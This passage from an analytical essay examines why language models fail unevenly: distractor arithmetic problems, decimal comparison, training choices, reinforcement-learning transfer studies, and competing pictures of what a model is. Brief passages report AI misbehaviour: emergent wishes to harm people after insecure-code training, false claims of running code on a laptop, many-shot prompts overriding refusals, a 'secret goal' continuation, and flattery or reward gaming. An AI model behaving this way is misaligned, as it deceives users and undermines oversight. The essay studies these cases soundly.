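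o1-preview was still much more accurate when the answer was a likely sentence. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences but only 47% of the least likely, a gap of 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. The relative difference was smaller for o1-preview, which was about twice as accurate on likely sentences as on unlikely ones, while GPT-4 was about four times as accurate.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons. A model generates its working one probable token at a time, so the same pull towards probable text can operate there. If the model considers several possible answers, it may also favour the one that sounds most natural. A program that decodes the cipher would have neither problem. o1-preview is now two years old, and current models may decode these sentences almost perfectly. A researcher could test whether the pull remains by using examples hard enough to cause some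 errors, or by comparing how many tokens the models use.

### Kiwis that are too small

Written steps don't help if the model chooses a wrong step. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from Apple, added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

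Both models showed their working, and their arithmetic was correct. The mistake was deciding to subtract, so a code tool would also have returned 185. Details like this lowered accuracy in every model the team tested. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and o1-preview's also fell significantly. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models had seen many similar problems where such a remark did call for subtraction. They also noticed models multiplying when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

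The team tried to improve the models' accuracy by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. In one test, the examples were solutions to other versions of the same question, without the irrelevant detail. These helped some of the weaker models a lot, but others still had most of the drop in accuracy. In another test, each example included an irrelevant detail that the solution correctly ignored. These didn't help Llama 3 8B, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. The second result is stronger evidence of a real weakness than the kiwi example, because the prompts showed the models that some details don't matter.

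Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models match patterns instead of reasoning formally, based partly on a separate experiment. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems, and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions.

Długosz and colleagues re-ran this experiment with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight, even before correcting for the number of models tested. With just 100 original questions, a model that is right 80% of the time can easily score 4 points higher or lower by chance. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the ranges were closely aligned. In five of the eight models, the change wasn't significant with any of four other prompt formats. Two of those formats asked for code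 and two for an ordinary written solution, so arithmetic can't have been the only problem.

This criticism is a good reason to doubt that changing only the names and numbers makes most models fail. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that the drop is zero. Długosz and colleagues also didn't test problems with irrelevant details or any of OpenAI's models, so their criticism doesn't apply to the kiwi result.

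A more charitable explanation of the kiwi error is that school problems seldom mention a fact for no reason, so the remark about size may look like a hint that the small kiwis don't count. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they wouldn't expect a change of names alone to confuse a pupil who understands mathematics, but they didn't measure this. Giving the kiwi problems to schoolchildren would show how much of the error comes from the conventions of school problems.

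In *DIMSUM* (2025), a group of Llama models, including the old Llama 2 13B, solved the kiwi problem correctly after receiving an outline of how its statements relate. This suggests that they could do the calculation once someone had worked out those relations for them. But the outline labelled the small kiwis as background to the number picked on Sunday, which reveals much of the solution, and *DIMSUM* describes this result for only one problem.

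Melanie Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses the kiwi problem to illustrate how brittle today's systems are. That study tested models from 2024 or earlier, so it can't by itself show that current models are brittle. The tests based on the car wash question are better evidence, because in them much newer models followed a familiar cue to an answer that the situation ruled out. Current models may no longer subtract the small kiwis, but they can still choose a calculation because it fits a familiar pattern.

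### Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?

Several familiar patterns could lead a model to judge 9.11 larger than 9.9. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after 9:9, and in software, version 9.11 comes after version 9.9. A tokeniser may also split the numbers so that "11" and "9" become separate tokens, and 11 is larger than 9. Limited computation is an unlikely cause, since comparing two decimals takes very little.

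Karpathy didn't name the researchers who found the verse-related activity, but the claim probably comes from Transluce, a research lab that built a tool for viewing and suppressing groups of active neurons in Llama. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter on the forum LessWrong, a user described trying the tool after Llama answered that "berry" contains no r's. The active neurons included groups related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "rs" is also an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama answered that there are two.

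The user wrote that this had "a similar shape" to fixing the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11, which suggests that suppressing distracting neurons had corrected that error too. If so, the associations helped cause the mistake in Llama. The "berry" case is also a reason not to blame every spelling mistake on tokenisation, since the change corrected the answer while the letters stayed hidden.

Both examples are weak evidence about models in general. Someone who keeps suppressing groups of neurons until the answer is right will sometimes succeed by luck, especially when there are only two possible answers. A convincing experiment would need hundreds of new decimal pairs and a comparison with suppressing random neurons. Even then, another model might make the same mistake because the numbers resemble software versions.

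A reasoning model can easily avoid the error by writing 9.9 as 9.90 and comparing 90 with 11. The results with o1-preview make it plausible that newer models do something like this. But as with "strawberry", a correct answer to the famous question isn't good evidence of this, because the model may have learned it from people discussing the mistake.

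## Which weaknesses come from what developers train models to do?

Developers could probably train away the decimal error, because a short program can produce millions of pairs like 9.11 and 9.9 and check the model's answers. Developers choose which tasks models practice this way, and those choices may explain weaknesses that tokens and limited computation don't.

### Practice with automatic marking

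Karpathy argued in *Verifiability*, a post from November 2025, that models improve quickly at tasks they can practise. The model has to be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get a score from an automated process. Repairing a program meets all three conditions, because software can restore the broken version, run the repair against tests, and repeat this thousands of times. Running a company meets none of them. Nobody can return the company to its starting state, each attempt takes years, and people will disagree about how well it went.

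Conventional software automates tasks that a programmer can specify step by step. Karpathy argues that training extends automation to tasks whose results a developer can verify, even if nobody can write down how to do them. He expected models to improve rapidly at mathematics, code and puzzles, possibly surpassing the best human experts. Progress would be slower in creative work, strategy and tasks that need common sense, because developers would have to rely on imitation or hope that the model generalised from what it had practised. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which trains models on tasks with checkable results, became a major new stage of training in 2025, according to Karpathy's review of that year, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

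But verifiability alone can't explain models' uneven abilities, because counting letters is as easy to mark as any mathematics problem, and models were bad at it for a long time. In his April 2026 talk *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy (2026) therefore explained jaggedness as a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Companies build training environments for work that customers pay for, such as programming, and leave out many other tasks that they could easily mark. The car wash question may be one of these. In a post about the talk, Karpathy (2026) wrote that revenue influences what developers put into reinforcement learning, and that he was still "not 100% satisfied" with his explanation.

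He also published a summary of the talk that an AI model had written from the transcript and his earlier posts. That summary, in Karpathy (2026), *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, turns the idea into a formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Karpathy said the text had no glaring mistakes, but the formula is only a rule of thumb. Its factors have no units, and it partly counts economic value twice, because economic value mostly works by attracting training attention. Taken literally, the multiplication would also prevent models from being especially good at tasks without a score, yet they learned to write fluent prose from pretraining.

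Some apparent examples of jaggedness compare two different models. Karpathy contrasted ChatGPT's voice mode, which fumbles simple questions, with OpenAI's best coding model, which can spend an hour restructuring a large program. He said the coding model had progressed because its results can be checked and are valuable to businesses. But Willison (2026) points out that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. OpenAI may have neglected voice mode, but the contrast doesn't show that a single model has uneven abilities.

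### How models learned chess

Chess is Karpathy's main example of how a model's abilities depend on what developers choose to train. He said that GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5 because someone at OpenAI had decided to add a huge amount of chess data to pretraining, whereas many people had attributed the improvement to general progress.

OpenAI has confirmed part of this. An appendix to its paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves, all by players rated at least 1800, a good club standard. The appendix doesn't give the number of games or compare the data with GPT-3.5's. The paper also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family solved more chess puzzles without further training, so size probably contributed too.

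A forum post, *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess*, roughly estimates how much of OpenAI's training text is chess. When a base model writes without a prompt, its output should roughly reflect the mix of documents in its training text. About 4% of the texts that OpenAI's davinci-002 generated this way were chess games, as were about 1% of those from babbage-002. The share of tokens is probably smaller because game records are short. If a game were a quarter as long as the average document, 4% of documents would be about 1% of tokens. According to the post, OpenAI may have added some of the chess in later fine-tuning, and neither model is GPT-4.

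The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is also less clear than Karpathy suggests. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, described how gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play well although nobody had designed it for chess. More than a year later, Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reported that it was still an exception and that most language models were terrible at the game. The blogger Dynomight then got the newer GPT-4o to play almost as well by giving it three examples and having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one. GPT-4o evidently had much of the skill already, but an ordinary chat prompt didn't bring it out. How two generations of models compare at chess therefore depends on which versions people test and how they prompt them.

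An experiment with small models is better evidence that data can create a narrow skill. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes two models, with 25 and 50 million weights, trained only on records of chess games. They won 46% and 64% of their games against the chess program Stockfish 16 at level 0, which is rated roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 of their games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the models weren't just repeating games from memory. Models this small have little general ability, so the chess data must have produced the skill.

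This supports Karpathy's claim about training data but shows that verifiability alone does little to make a model good at a task. Chess meets all three of his conditions, and other programs have mastered it by playing against themselves, but the language models learned it by imitating recorded games. In November 2024, Willison wrote that no model from any company except OpenAI had shown skill at chess.

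### Testing the account

Developers seldom publish what they train models on, so people can easily explain any strength or weakness by claiming that developers did or didn't prioritize it. To test this explanation, researchers need predictions they can check without guessing what a company did.

If some weaknesses come from what developers train models to do, at least three predictions follow. A model should improve quickly at a neglected task once someone builds an automatic scorer for it and trains the model on it. Models should stay weak at tasks that are easy to mark but have no commercial value. And training on mathematics and code should improve those skills more than others. Researchers can test the last prediction on open models, where they control the training.

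### Does practice at mathematics help with anything else?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains in mathematics to other tasks than models trained to imitate worked solutions. The models trained by imitation often became worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

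Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers then trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the right answer. Two others imitated correct solutions from a larger model, which had written them either with or without a long stage of thinking. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind, calculated from the individual results:

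| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitation, with long thinking | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Imitation, without long thinking | 32.2% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

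Much of the improvement in other reasoning comes from one planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7% and all three trained copies scored between 65% and 70%. Such a large jump after training on mathematics suggests that the base model had often failed to answer in the required format. With this test excluded, reinforcement learning still raised the average by about 10 points, but imitation with long thinking raised it by only about 1.

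The losses may also come partly from the form of the answers. On a test about hallucination, the copy that imitated long thinking scored 2.3%, compared with 35.7% for the base model. When asked to write a resignation email, it filled its reply with words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". It may have kept most of its knowledge but started deliberating where the test expected a short answer.

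Huan and colleagues calculate a transfer index by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics, then multiplying by 100. The index is misleading here. For other reasoning, the copy that imitated solutions without long thinking has an index of 741.5 because it barely improved at mathematics, while the reinforcement learning copy has 79.6. Without the planning test, the reinforcement learning copy's index would fall to about 15.

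Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved some individual scores much more than others. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming problems, but only from 37.6% to 40.2% on medical questions. A score for following instructions rose from 69.2% to 70.0%. The training helped most with subjects where, as in mathematics, it helps to work carefully in steps. This is roughly what Karpathy's account predicts, although he might not have expected the science score to rise so much.

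Reinforcement learning may have preserved other abilities because the model was trained on text it had written itself. Its token probabilities stayed much closer to the base model's than did those of the copy trained to imitate solutions without long thinking. But the copies trained by imitation differed in two ways, since they received no reward and learned from another model's writing. Training another copy to imitate its own correct solutions would show which difference mattered.

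Training on a reward can also worsen a model's performance on tasks the reward doesn't score. In *AbstentionBench*, for example, reinforcement learning made Tülu 3 abstain less often. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks can miss this kind of harm.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Practice may teach a model something new, or it may make the model do more often what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem, then

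chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With one attempt, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. With hundreds of attempts, it shows which problems the model can solve at all. In an invented example with two problems, training makes the model much better at problem A but makes it stop solving problem B:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
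|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

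With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the school mathematics problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

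One reason for the pattern is that reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if every attempt fails. In some of these experiments, the model made eight attempts at a problem in each round. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the model will solve the problem at least once in only about 8% of rounds. Allowing 32 attempts helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

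A curriculum, which moves from easier tasks to harder ones, might get around this by first teaching skills that make success on a hard problem more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that such training can extend a model's reasoning beyond the base model, so researchers still disagree about whether the limit is general. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would remove it.

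They also found that a model could exceed its base model's limits by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Imitation can therefore add abilities, although in Huan and colleagues' experiment it worsened performance on other tasks. The comparison doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can create new abilities, because some of the methods the model learned from DeepSeek-R1 may have come from DeepSeek-R1's own reinforcement learning.

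A skill that appears in one attempt out of fifty is nearly useless to someone who sees only one answer, so greater reliability matters a great deal. Yue and colleagues' results are compatible with Karpathy's claim that checkable tasks improve fastest. But they cast doubt on his suggestion that practice could take models beyond the best experts, since practice in these experiments mostly helped models make better use of what the base model could already do.

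### Working code and good code

It is much easier to score whether a program works than whether it is clear, because tests can check only the first. In the April 2026 talk, Karpathy complained that models' code often worked but was bloated, repetitive and brittle. He also couldn't get models to keep simplifying microGPT, his very short program for training a small language model. He thought that reinforcement learning probably included no reward for elegant code, or not a good enough one. This is one programmer's impression, but a lack of training text about programming can't easily explain why models would be better at making code work than at making it clear, since both are programming skills.

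Tests can also miss a bad design. One of Karpathy's apps, MenuGen, let users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through Stripe. A coding agent wrote code that matched purchases to accounts by email address, so a customer who used different addresses for Google and Stripe might not receive the credits. The code would pass any test in which the customer used the same address for both.

Developers can extend scoring to such tasks by having language models mark the work, often with a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. Karpathy suggests using a council of models to judge writing, and thinks that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. But O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* warns that verification might be harder than training the models.

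A council of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five judges picks the better of two essays 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes because they share a preference, such as one for long introductions, the majority will still be right only 70% of the time. Training makes this worse, because it rewards the model for whatever the judges like, including long introductions.

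If Karpathy is right about code, rewards of this kind hadn't closed the gap by April 2026. But he doesn't know what each company trains on, so he can't tell whether developers tried such rewards and failed or never seriously tried them. A controlled experiment would train one copy of a model with rubric scores and another without them. People who didn't know which copy produced which work would then judge it, including on qualities the rubric left out.

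### Rival explanations

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that models generalise far worse than people. If he is right, this is one reason it would matter so much whether developers can score a task. If models generalised as well as people do, long practice at mathematics and code would also improve their common sense.

The two views differ more about tasks that developers can score. If poor generalisation is the cause, models should fail on unusual cases even in these tasks. Karpathy described such a failure in October 2025, in an interview that Willison quotes. Coding agents kept misunderstanding nanochat, his program for building a small chat assistant, because they expected the usual ways of writing such code and he had used others. A lack of scores can't explain this, because developers can score code. Huan and colleagues' results show that the effects of training spread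 to some new subjects, but not how this compares with human learning. Making that comparison would require giving people and models the same new task and similar practice.

Ethan Mollick thinks a few bottlenecks can hold back a whole job. If a project takes 40 hours, and an AI system reduces 36 of them to one hour but can't do the other four, the project still takes five hours. Even if the system did its part instantly, that would save only one more hour, so further progress at tasks it already does well would hardly matter. Progress on the remaining task could suddenly make the whole job automatic.

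MenuGen had a bottleneck of this kind. Karpathy found writing the app easy compared with setting up its hosting, payments and sign-in, which meant clicking through websites designed for people. Better instructions and tools for agents could remove much of this work without any change to the model. Mollick's view explains why a small gap can have large effects, but not where the gap comes from.

Others expect broader training and larger models to fill the gaps. The chess puzzles that larger GPT-4 models solved better support this, and so does the rapid improvement in coding agents. Karpathy considered them unhelpful for nanochat in October 2025, but by December he could hardly remember when he had last corrected one. Programming is also the subject that developers train on most, however, so training attention predicts the same improvement. The views make clearer predictions about tasks without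 automatic scoring:

| Explanation | Prediction for tasks without automatic scoring | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability and attention | They lag until someone builds a good scorer and trains on it | They improve as fast as mathematics without new scorers or data |
| Poor generalisation | They improve only for cases close to the training examples | Training on a few subjects improves distant ones as much as it would in people |
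| Bottlenecks | Even one of them can hold up a whole job | Jobs speed up in line with models' average ability |
| Scale and broader training | They improve along with everything else | Larger models improve elsewhere but not on these tasks |

Huan and colleagues' results fall between these predictions. Training on mathematics improved the model's performance in subjects that the reward never scored, but the gains varied greatly. The researchers trained only one small model, so the results don't show whether much larger models would generalise more evenly.

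### Will the unevenness last?

Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, has given reasons to expect the unevenness in models' abilities to last, and there are also some in Karpathy's account. The results of a medical treatment or a business plan may take years, and faster computers don't shorten the wait. A developer can train on an early sign of success instead, but the model may learn to produce that sign without succeeding. Companies will also keep working on the most valuable tasks first, which leaves many others with little attention.

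Karpathy is more optimistic about individual weaknesses. He sees nothing fundamental that would stop models from learning to write elegant code, and says that developers haven't done the work yet. Both views could be correct, because developers may fix every weakness that becomes well known while users keep finding new ones. For example, models learned to count the letters in "strawberry" and then failed the car wash question.

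Newer models' abilities therefore look more even than they are when tested on famous failures, and less even when tested on newly discovered ones. To measure whether unevenness is declining, researchers would have to draw new tasks at random from ordinary work for each generation of models, before anyone knew which tasks the models would fail.

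## Which general picture of a language model best predicts these failures?

Tokens, limited computation and the choice of training tasks each explain some failures. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer can't work through all these causes, and usually relies on a simpler picture of what a language model is. Several writers have proposed such pictures, which all explain some known failures but are much worse at predicting new ones.

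### Ghosts shaped by rewards

In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Karpathy wrote that AI companies are "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals. By ghosts he meant imperfect replicas of people, distilled from documents that people wrote. An animal is born with abilities that evolution put in its genes. A baby zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how by moving its muscles at random. Pretraining, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution", gives a language model its starting point by training it to imitate web text.

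Two months later, in *The space of minds* (2025), Karpathy compared the pressures that shape animals and models. Evolution gave animals drives such as fear and curiosity because these helped them survive. Developers train models to imitate text and then to earn rewards on tasks, and they choose between versions partly by how many people use them each day. He therefore expects a model to imitate whatever text it is given, to guess what a task's scorer rewards, and to flatter the average user. He also expects uneven abilities, because training puts less pressure on a model to be good at everything than evolution puts on an animal. An animal that fails at one of many tasks may die, but a model faces no such consequence for miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

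The ghost picture is hard to refute. If a model seemed to fear being switched off, that could suggest it had an animal's drives, but imitation could also explain it, because web text is full of people who fear death. Karpathy also allows that further training could make models more or less like animals. When an interviewer asked in April 2026 what the idea changes in practice, he said he didn't know if it had "direct practical power". He recommended being suspicious of a model and learning from experience where it works. His most specific predictions come from his account of which tasks developers can score and choose to train on, and he could make the same predictions without the ghost picture.

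### A network that simulates characters

In September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the pseudonymous writer janus argued instead that a language model is like the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks without being either. In this picture, a model can write characters who have goals without having any itself. According to *Janus Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers had sorted future AI systems into those that pursue a goal, those that follow orders and those that answer questions. janus argued that language models fit none of these categories.

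*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied this to chat assistants. The simple version of its view is that the assistant plays a single character, while the more careful version is that it maintains many possible characters at once.

Under the careful version, a model in Huang and colleagues' number-guessing test that maintained ten possible characters, each with a different number, should say yes to about one guess in ten. Most of the models almost never said yes. This is hard to explain by saying that they were simulating people who usually say no to a first guess, because a faithful simulation of someone who has picked a number should say yes when the guess is right.

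Marks, Lindsey and Olah developed the idea at Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In their account, pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would respond that way. For example, models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people. When researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code, the same code no longer implied a malicious author, and the effect disappeared.

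If the network builds the Assistant partly from human characters, we should expect some of the facts it invents to suit a human being. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A lack of knowledge explains why a model might say something false in these cases, but not why both inventions suit a human being.

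Miscounted letters are harder for this view to explain, because people who can do advanced mathematics don't make such mistakes. Marks and colleagues compare the network to a novelist whose character says that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know the correct temperature. The comparison is reasonable, but if we accept it, almost no factual error can count as evidence against the view. Users also still have to find out for themselves what the network doesn't know.

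Evidence on whether the character and the network are separate is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the format of a conversation, it treated them as part of a programming file and completed the file. The helpful Assistant was absent, as the view predicts. In another test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads would lead to a probability exercise and tails to a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the base model typically gave both about equal chances across 50 versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user.

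Marks and colleagues don't think current evidence settles how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. On one extreme view, the network has goals of its own and merely plays the character. On the other, the network is a neutral simulator and only the character has goals.

### Three layers

Jan Kulveit's *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* adds a layer of reflexes to the character and the network. This surface layer produces stock replies to particular cues, such as refusing a harmless joke because it contains an alarming word. Kulveit compares this to a diner who answers a waiter's "Enjoy your meal" with "You too". The character lies beneath it, and training has made it stable, as Gandalf's is throughout *The Lord of the Rings*. The deepest layer is the predictor, which models everything in the conversation, including the user.

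The layers can override each other. A user who explains the context may get a more thoughtful answer instead of a stock reply. A very long prompt full of invented conversations in which an assistant agrees to harmful requests can make the predictor continue that pattern, even though the character would usually refuse.

Kulveit developed the model by talking to Claude at length and wrote the essay with its help. He calls the facts the model explains "retrodictions", since he already knew them, and says that nobody has the tools to verify a model of this type. A review posted with the essay about a year later, apparently by Kulveit, adds that trained characters turned out to be deeper than ordinary roles and closer to humans than expected.

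The car wash error could be a reflex in Kulveit's surface layer, with the short distance triggering the advice to walk. This stretches his idea, though, because his own examples are refusals, disclaimers and stock phrases. Researchers could call any mistake a reflex after seeing it, so for the idea to predict errors, they would have to list the triggers beforehand and show that removing one also removes the error.

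### Libraries, markets and indifference to truth

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in 2025 that a large model is a cultural technology, and Melanie Mitchell took up the idea in 2026. They compare a model to a library or a market, both of which let people use what many others know. Someone who takes this view will ask what people have written about a subject and how well the model summarises it, not whether the model believes what it says.

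Comparing a language model to a library explains invented references poorly, because a library doesn't stock books that nobody wrote. A market price is a better comparison. It combines what thousands of buyers and sellers know but loses the details. A language model also loses details, and it replaces them with typical ones. Evidence that a model has information about itself that no text contains would count against this view. Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o predicted them, which may be such evidence, though models nearly identical to Llama might have done just as well.

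Hicks and colleagues (2024) hold that models are indifferent to truth. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and people who don't care whether what they say is true. Indifference to truth describes pretraining well, since a model gets the same reward for predicting a true sentence as for a false one.

It describes assistants less well. Their internal signals for unfamiliar names affect whether they decline to answer. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to say "I don't know", it gave up a much larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. If those replies had been unrelated to what it could get right, it would have given up equal shares of both. A defender of the picture could reply that the model was tracking familiarity instead of truth. False associations about famous people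 support that reply, because a detector often can't distinguish them from correct recall.

### Four failures compared

The table applies each picture to four failures. "After" means the picture fits a failure people already knew about, or its general claims lead to that failure only with hindsight. "Before" means someone used the picture to predict that type of failure in advance.

| Picture | Invented biography | Mistaken identity | Wrong account of its own arithmetic | Easy failure beside hard success |
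|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosts | Imitates a typical biography (after) | Imitates well-known assistants (after) | Imitates human explanations (after) | Weak at tasks that developers didn't train (partly before) |
| Simulated characters | Plays someone who knows the answer (after) | Plays a famous assistant, or a person (after) | Plays someone who learned to carry at school (after) | No clear prediction |
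| Three layers | The predictor supplies what the character lacks (after) | Training hasn't fixed the character firmly (after) | The predictor supplies a human method (after) | A familiar cue sets off a reflex (after) |
| Cultural technology | Mixes details of real lives (after) | Gives the most common answer in the text (after) | Gives the textbook method (after) | Strong where people have written a lot (after) |
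| Indifference to truth | Aims to be plausible (after) | Aims to be plausible (after) | Aims to be plausible (after) | No clear prediction |

We can't use the first three failures to decide which picture is best, because all five pictures predict much the same thing, that a model lacking the right information produces what people would typically write. For invented facts, the theorem about facts seen once is easier to test than any of these pictures.

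Karpathy's account does best on the last column. In November 2025, about three months before the car wash question spread, he wrote that models would improve more slowly at tasks that need common sense. But he already knew of similar failures, and his forecast was too broad to pick out that question. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he also wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks because developers can train models on tasks similar to those in the benchmarks. This leads to the more specific prediction that a model should score lower on a new test of the same skill than its developers' published results suggest.

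### Predictions that could separate the pictures

The pictures differ more in their predictions about experiments than about well-known failures. Karpathy said in April 2026 that yelling at a model won't make it work better or worse. Marks and colleagues' view gives some reason to doubt this, since people often do worse when they are upset. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse at those times. However, difficult situations could have caused both. Researchers could settle whether yelling matters by giving a model the same tasks hundreds of times with calm and angry instructions.

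Marks and colleagues also predict that if a model is trained to keep its developer's hidden instructions private by claiming it has none, it will become more willing to lie about other things. They predict no such effect if the model is trained to reply that it can't reveal them.

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model to say "I don't know" about facts it lacks, and another copy to say it about facts it can recall. Marks and colleagues' view implies that only the second copy should become less honest on unrelated subjects, because only its examples imply a character who hides what it knows. The library comparison gives no reason to expect the two copies to differ in honesty.

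For mistaken identity, the simulation view implies that training a model on ordinary documents about an assistant should change how the assistant behaves, even without example conversations. Marks and colleagues describe some evidence for this from a 2023 experiment, in which researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A developer could therefore try to correct a model's account of who built it by adding articles about the model to its training text.

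### Do psychological words help?

Marks and colleagues defend describing the Assistant in human terms, but not describing the network that produces it that way. For example, they expect an Assistant that prefers not to answer harmful questions to also object to being retrained to answer them. Shanahan and colleagues similarly use the idea of role-play to discuss apparent deception and self-awareness in familiar words. They warn that people who take these words too literally will exaggerate how similar these systems are to humans and overlook deep differences.

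Even Karpathy, who warns against thinking of models as animals, writes that a model "deeply craves an upvote from the average user". Imagining this craving is a quick way to predict that a model will flatter users. But someone who takes it literally may also expect a bad rating to hurt the model, which doesn't follow from how developers trained it.

These words are most useful for predicting an assistant's manner, such as when it will apologise, refuse or give in to pressure. Developers shaped that manner with conversations written by or for people, so what we expect of a person often holds for the assistant too. The words are much less reliable for predicting what a model can do. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, could not name her son, whereas a person who can do the first can also do the second. "It knows" should therefore mean only that the model gives the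 right answer to a particular type of question.

The words people use to describe language models may also affect later models. Kulveit warns that theories about language models can be self-fulfilling, because models are so good at continuing patterns in text. Marks and colleagues give an example of a model apparently following stories about AI. They started Claude Opus 4's reply with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. They think post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged that goal.

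Smith and colleagues prefer the word "confabulation", which describes the cause of an invented biography better than "hallucination" does. It fits Claude's account of carrying the 1 even better, because people also explain their choices with reasons they have inferred. But neither word suits every failure. Naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace is more like mixing up two memories, and recommending a walk to the car wash is bad reasoning.

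Both words can also suggest that a model normally checks its facts and has briefly stopped. A base model produces true and false sentences by the same calculation, which is the strongest point in Hicks and colleagues' favour. "Hallucination" is still a workable name for the result, as long as nobody treats it as an explanation. When describing the cause, it is clearer to say whether the model lacked the fact, retrieved the wrong one or reasoned badly.

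### How well people forecast a model's errors

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. After training on the judgements, BERT, a small language model, could predict from the text of the two questions whether people would revise their estimate, with an AUROC of 0.81. The results also suggested that a wrong answer is more likely than a right one to change someone's estimate.

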